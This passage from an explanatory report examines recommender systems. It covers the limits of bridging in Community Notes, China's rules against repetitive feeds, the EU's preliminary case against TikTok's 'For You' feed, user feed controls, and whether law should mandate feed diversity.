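A bridging system can miss disagreements that don't follow the divide it has learned. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Suppose two conservatives disagree about whether to trust health agencies, but both find a note about vaccines helpful. The note has bridged their disagreement, but a model that has learned only the left–right divide treats them as already agreeing.

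This may affect which notes X shows. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically. Of these notes, X showed 71.5% of the ones that were least divisive on the second line and 11.7% of the ones that were most divisive on it. Some of the rejected notes may have been less helpful, so the gap doesn't show how many good notes the system missed.

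Bridging can also exclude minority views. If a small ethnic group reports mistreatment that most people on both left and right deny, its posts will score badly even if they are accurate. This would be a failure under the critical theory of democracy, which holds that recommenders should give such voices prominence. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that such systems press minority raters to conform to the majority. Alimohammadi's group would instead give more weight to raters who have proved reliable.

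Requiring agreement also slows the system and leaves many posts without a visible note. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note display a note. Notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. Missing notes could also mislead people. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

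A related problem is that small language communities may have too few raters for a note to win support from both sides. X shows 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of raters seems to explain the gap. Having few raters may also make a system easier to manipulate. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

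Bridging has less evidence behind it as a way to rank feeds than its use in Community Notes might suggest. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm closest to bridging, Diverse Approval, did not significantly reduce polarisation on its own.

### From individual feeds to a whole society

As in other A/B tests, the two groups affect each other, so experiments on individuals may understate what a platform could achieve by changing everyone's feed. If Ana's new feed leads her to stop sharing insults, Ben, who is in the control group, also sees fewer of them. Stray and colleagues also expect politicians and journalists to write more constructively if that wins them a larger audience, but they could not test this because changing a few thousand feeds is not enough to alter anyone's incentives.

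Changing recommendations for everyone could also have a smaller effect, or a different kind of effect. Politicians and activists might learn to write divisive messages that the ranking model scores as constructive. If people mostly recoil from opposing views, showing everyone more of them could increase division across a whole country, as the *Radicalization Kinetics* simulation suggests. A small group can also become much more extreme without changing the average much.

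*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for all users. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, though it rises in about a third of the runs. Users also spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already retweet. But the feed shows people only those accounts, so it can't reproduce the process that Gauthier and colleagues consider important, in which an algorithm leads people to new accounts that they then keep following.

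The experiments lasted from less than half an hour to six months, which is too short to show whether a small effect would build up over several years or stop growing once people got used to the new feed. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for users to adjust, but it was probably too short for parties, newspapers and campaigns. Most of these experiments also took place in the US, several of them around elections, when people see more political posts than usual and may be harder to persuade.

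A platform could learn more by changing the feeds in some regions and leaving them unchanged in others, so that friends and local politicians would mostly be in the same group. But with only a few dozen regions to compare, a local scandal or a close election could easily hide a change of one or two points on the thermometer.

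## What do laws and platforms require or offer?

Governments have started to regulate recommendations without waiting for experiments on whole societies. China's rules treat repetitive content as a problem in itself, while the European Union (EU) requires large platforms to explain their recommenders and assess the harm these systems might do. Neither sets a minimum level of diversity for feeds.

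### China's rules on repetition

The Chinese central government set the basic rules in its *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 12 encourages platforms to reduce repeated content and spread out similar items. Platforms face no penalty for ignoring it, because neither of the provisions' lists of punishable articles includes it.

Other articles are binding. Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 10 forbids unlawful or harmful keywords as the basis for user tags, the labels for a person's interests that a platform uses to choose content. Article 17 requires platforms to let people choose or delete their tags, and to offer either recommendations that ignore personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a platform refuses to correct a breach of any of these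 three articles, or the breach is serious, regulators can suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). For a large company, the suspension is the greater threat.

The switches for turning off recommendations were hard to find at first. In *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese commentary translated by the US think tank CSIS, an IT professional describes needing some time to find them in several major apps. The writer also expected enforcement to be a problem, because a recommender's effects only show up statistically, over a long time and many users, while an inspector who finds a banned post knows at once that moderation has failed.

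### The campaign against information cocoons

From November 2024 to 14 February 2025, four Chinese agencies ran a campaign against several uses of algorithms, including price discrimination and recommendations that create what Sunstein called "information cocoons". According to the technology news site TechNode, the agencies' notice prohibited pushing highly homogeneous content that induces addiction. That ban went further than the encouragement in Article 12.

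*“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide by the lawyer Cai, explains the campaign's checklist for companies. Platforms had to let people skip choosing interest tags, and show fewer similar items after someone tapped "not interested". They could not keep asking people who had switched personalisation off to turn it back on. They also had to make feeds more varied by removing duplicates and spreading out similar items, and to summarise the results for inspectors. Cai's account includes no minimum number of topics and no maximum number of similar videos in a row.

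Spreading out similar items may not make a feed more varied by the usual measures. If 12 of the 20 videos in a feed are about cooking, spreading them out breaks up runs of cooking videos but doesn't change intra-list diversity or entropy, because these measures ignore order.

In May 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced changes platforms had made. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, now let users see what they had recently viewed and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping app, added a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. But the regulator acknowledged that some features worked poorly and much recommended content was low quality, and it promised regular inspections.

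Most figures published since then count activity. Douyin's website explaining its algorithm had more than 2 million visits in under a year, according to Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示*. The article describes an interactive demonstration that Douyin added to the site. Visitors can move a slider to see how random variation makes a list of recommendations more diverse, but this doesn't change their own feeds.

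Later orders have had other aims. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports that 14 shopping, travel and delivery platforms had adopted 63 measures and made 139 commitments, including promises to curb price discrimination. Independent evidence on whether Chinese feeds have become more varied is still lacking.

### When a government also chooses the content

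China's provisions also require platforms to promote certain content. Article 6 requires them to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the Party's message. Article 11 requires them to display content that fits mainstream values in prominent places, such as home pages and trending-topic lists.

The social network Weibo is one example. Li, Lei and Zhou (2025), in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*, report a talk by its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, at an event that the internet regulator organised. Wang said that the number of topics hosted by media organisations in Weibo's top ten had risen by 90% in the second half of 2024 compared with the previous period. Weibo gives "positive energy" topics extra traffic. It also lets media organisations add labels such as "official response" to their posts, and uses the labels to give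 original content more weight in recommendations.

Promotion of this kind can raise a diversity score. Suppose a feed has ten cooking videos, so its intra-list diversity by topic is 0. If the platform replaces three of them with state media reports on a bridge, a harvest and a summit, 24 of the 45 pairs of items differ in topic, and the score rises to 0.53. If every user gets the same three reports, individual diversity has risen, but so has user homogenisation, and the state has chosen the items that users' feeds have in common.

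The campaign against cocoons was also part of a wider programme of content control called "Clean and Clear". According to an official article translated by Cowhig (2026), more than 60 campaigns in this series removed 828 million items between 2021 and 2025. A democratic government could misuse a diversity rule too, if the same officials enforced it and decided which content counted as a healthy addition.

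### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates how platforms operate more than what people may post. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) summarises two of its rules on recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

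A feed without profiling isn't necessarily more diverse. A platform could comply by showing everyone the same popular videos, which might broaden one person's range of topics but would make different people's feeds more alike.

Articles 34 and 35 come closer to regulating repetition. They require the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", including those from the design of their recommenders, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include harm to users' mental health, so a platform can break the law by doing too little about harmful repetition in its feed.

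#### The case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced preliminary findings on repetitive recommendations in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission argues that TikTok responds to interest in a subject by recommending more and more of it, and that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

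Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. A "what I eat in a day" video may be harmless on its own but harmful when hundreds appear in a row. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, the investigators analysed about 20,000 videos as well as internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's methods for diversifying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

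The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can challenge them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

TikTok's risk report shows why compliance is hard to judge. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok uses "dispersion models" to break up series of videos on themes that are allowed but could be harmful when seen in quantity. TikTok's report doesn't disclose how much repetition the models tolerate. TikTok rated the remaining risk "Medium", partly on the basis of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that removals are the wrong evidence, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't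 remove.

A randomised test would give better evidence, but it means withholding a safeguard from some people. Martin reports that TikTok made changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have prevented his death. KGI's proposal to exempt some users from design changes for a year or more is therefore much easier to defend for an ordinary change in ranking than for a safety feature.

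#### Audits

The DSA also requires independent audits, but the first ones revealed little about recommenders. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* by the DSA Observatory, three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found auditors reluctant to assess systemic risks, especially those involving recommenders. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that platforms and auditors defined key terms inconsistently and assessed recommenders' performance in different ways. So two platforms' audits may not be comparable even if both are favourable.

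### What users can change in 2026

Platforms now offer more ways to influence a feed directly. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests and give feedback in their own words, which a language model interprets. Recommendations can change within the same session. Trattner describes the limits of this and other controls:

| Platform | Control | Limit |
|---|---|---|
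| Facebook | Requests in the user's own words | The system combines requests with its existing signals |
| Instagram | Topic settings | – |
| Instagram | Reset of recommendations | Later behaviour personalises the feed again |
| TikTok | Topic settings and keyword filters | Topic settings don't remove a subject entirely |

These controls can make a feed broader or narrower. Someone who asks Facebook for "more about sailing and less of everything else" will get a less varied feed if the control works.

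Trattner is mainly concerned with how long a user's request to pause or remove a topic lasts. Suppose Ana reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend has tests, then asks to see no more about it. If the system treats her request as one signal among many, a single click on a related article could bring the subject back. Trattner wants the request to stay in force for a stated period unless the user cancels it. EU guidelines from 2025 recommend feedback with lasting effects and permanent resets for minors, but they are voluntary.

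Few people seem to use such controls, though the data are thin. Isola complains that TikTok measures its tools by how many people adopt them, not by what they achieve. One such count, in TikTok's risk report, is 2,619,937 EU users in March 2025. That is about 1.6% of the 169 million people in the EU who used the app, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Evidence on whether feeds change is mostly qualitative. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users who had tried, with varying success, to remove unwanted content. So few interviews can't show how often the tools fail, but the accounts fit the Commission's finding that the effect of "not interested" wears off.

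An Australian draft law from September 2026 would require platforms to ask users from time to time whether they want a personalised feed or one that mostly shows accounts they follow (The New Daily, 2026). Fines could reach $100 million (Wilkes, 2026). Because the prompts would also reach people who never open their settings, more users would probably make a choice, but a feed of followed accounts may be narrower than the personalised one it replaces.

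### Should the law require diversity?

Platforms' commercial interests may lead them to provide too little variety. YouTube, for example, gained the most daily users with very light diversification. If more variety would also help creators or public debate, a platform that aimed only to increase daily users would not provide it. A legal requirement for variety would also protect people who don't know what their recommendations leave out.

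Users want different things, which is a reason to let them decide how diverse their recommendations are. Someone learning to cook may be happy with ten cooking videos, and a law that replaced half of them would make the app worse for that person. But choice helps only people who use it and can tell which option serves them, and the participants in Schleef's experiment had only a rough sense of which option did. Trattner supports stronger user controls but accepts that they can't replace safe defaults.

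Platforms can also argue that they are best placed to set the level of variety, because they can test many levels on millions of users. YouTube and Pinterest both found that some diversification brought users back, so they had a reason to adopt it without a law. The law firm Slaughter and May, writing about an earlier finding against TikTok's design, asks what regulators should have to prove before forcing a redesign that could destroy much of a platform's value to creators and advertisers. This objection is strongest against a general diversity rule, because the evidence that variety benefits users and society is mixed. It is weaker when a platform has itself identified a harm from repetition, as TikTok did in its risk report.

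Any general rule would also need a measure of diversity, and the choice of measure could decide which platforms comply. Suppose a law required an intra-list diversity of at least 0.5, and a teenager's feed had ten videos that all encouraged extreme thinness. A platform could label two each as food, fitness, fashion, health and daily life, so that 40 of the 45 pairs differed and the feed scored 0.89. The score would be 0 if a regulator labelled all ten "body image". The regulator could set the categories, but would then be deciding which differences between videos matter, for every subject and every platform.

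Basing a rule on a different measure of diversity wouldn't remove the problem. A calibration rule would let a platform keep showing thrillers to someone who had only watched thrillers. A platform could meet a coverage rule without changing most people's feeds. A rule against fragmentation would push everyone towards the same stories.

The EU's approach avoids some of these difficulties because it targets only harmful repetition. Regulators still have to define the harmful themes and decide how many similar videos are too many, but they don't need to score the variety of every feed. They could also check whether controls work as platforms promise. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns too soon and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. For example, researchers could give two sets of test accounts the same viewing history and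 tap "not interested" on diet videos in only one set. If diet videos fell from 20% of that set's feeds to 5% the next day but were back at 18% a month later, while the other set stayed at 20%, the button would have had almost no lasting effect.
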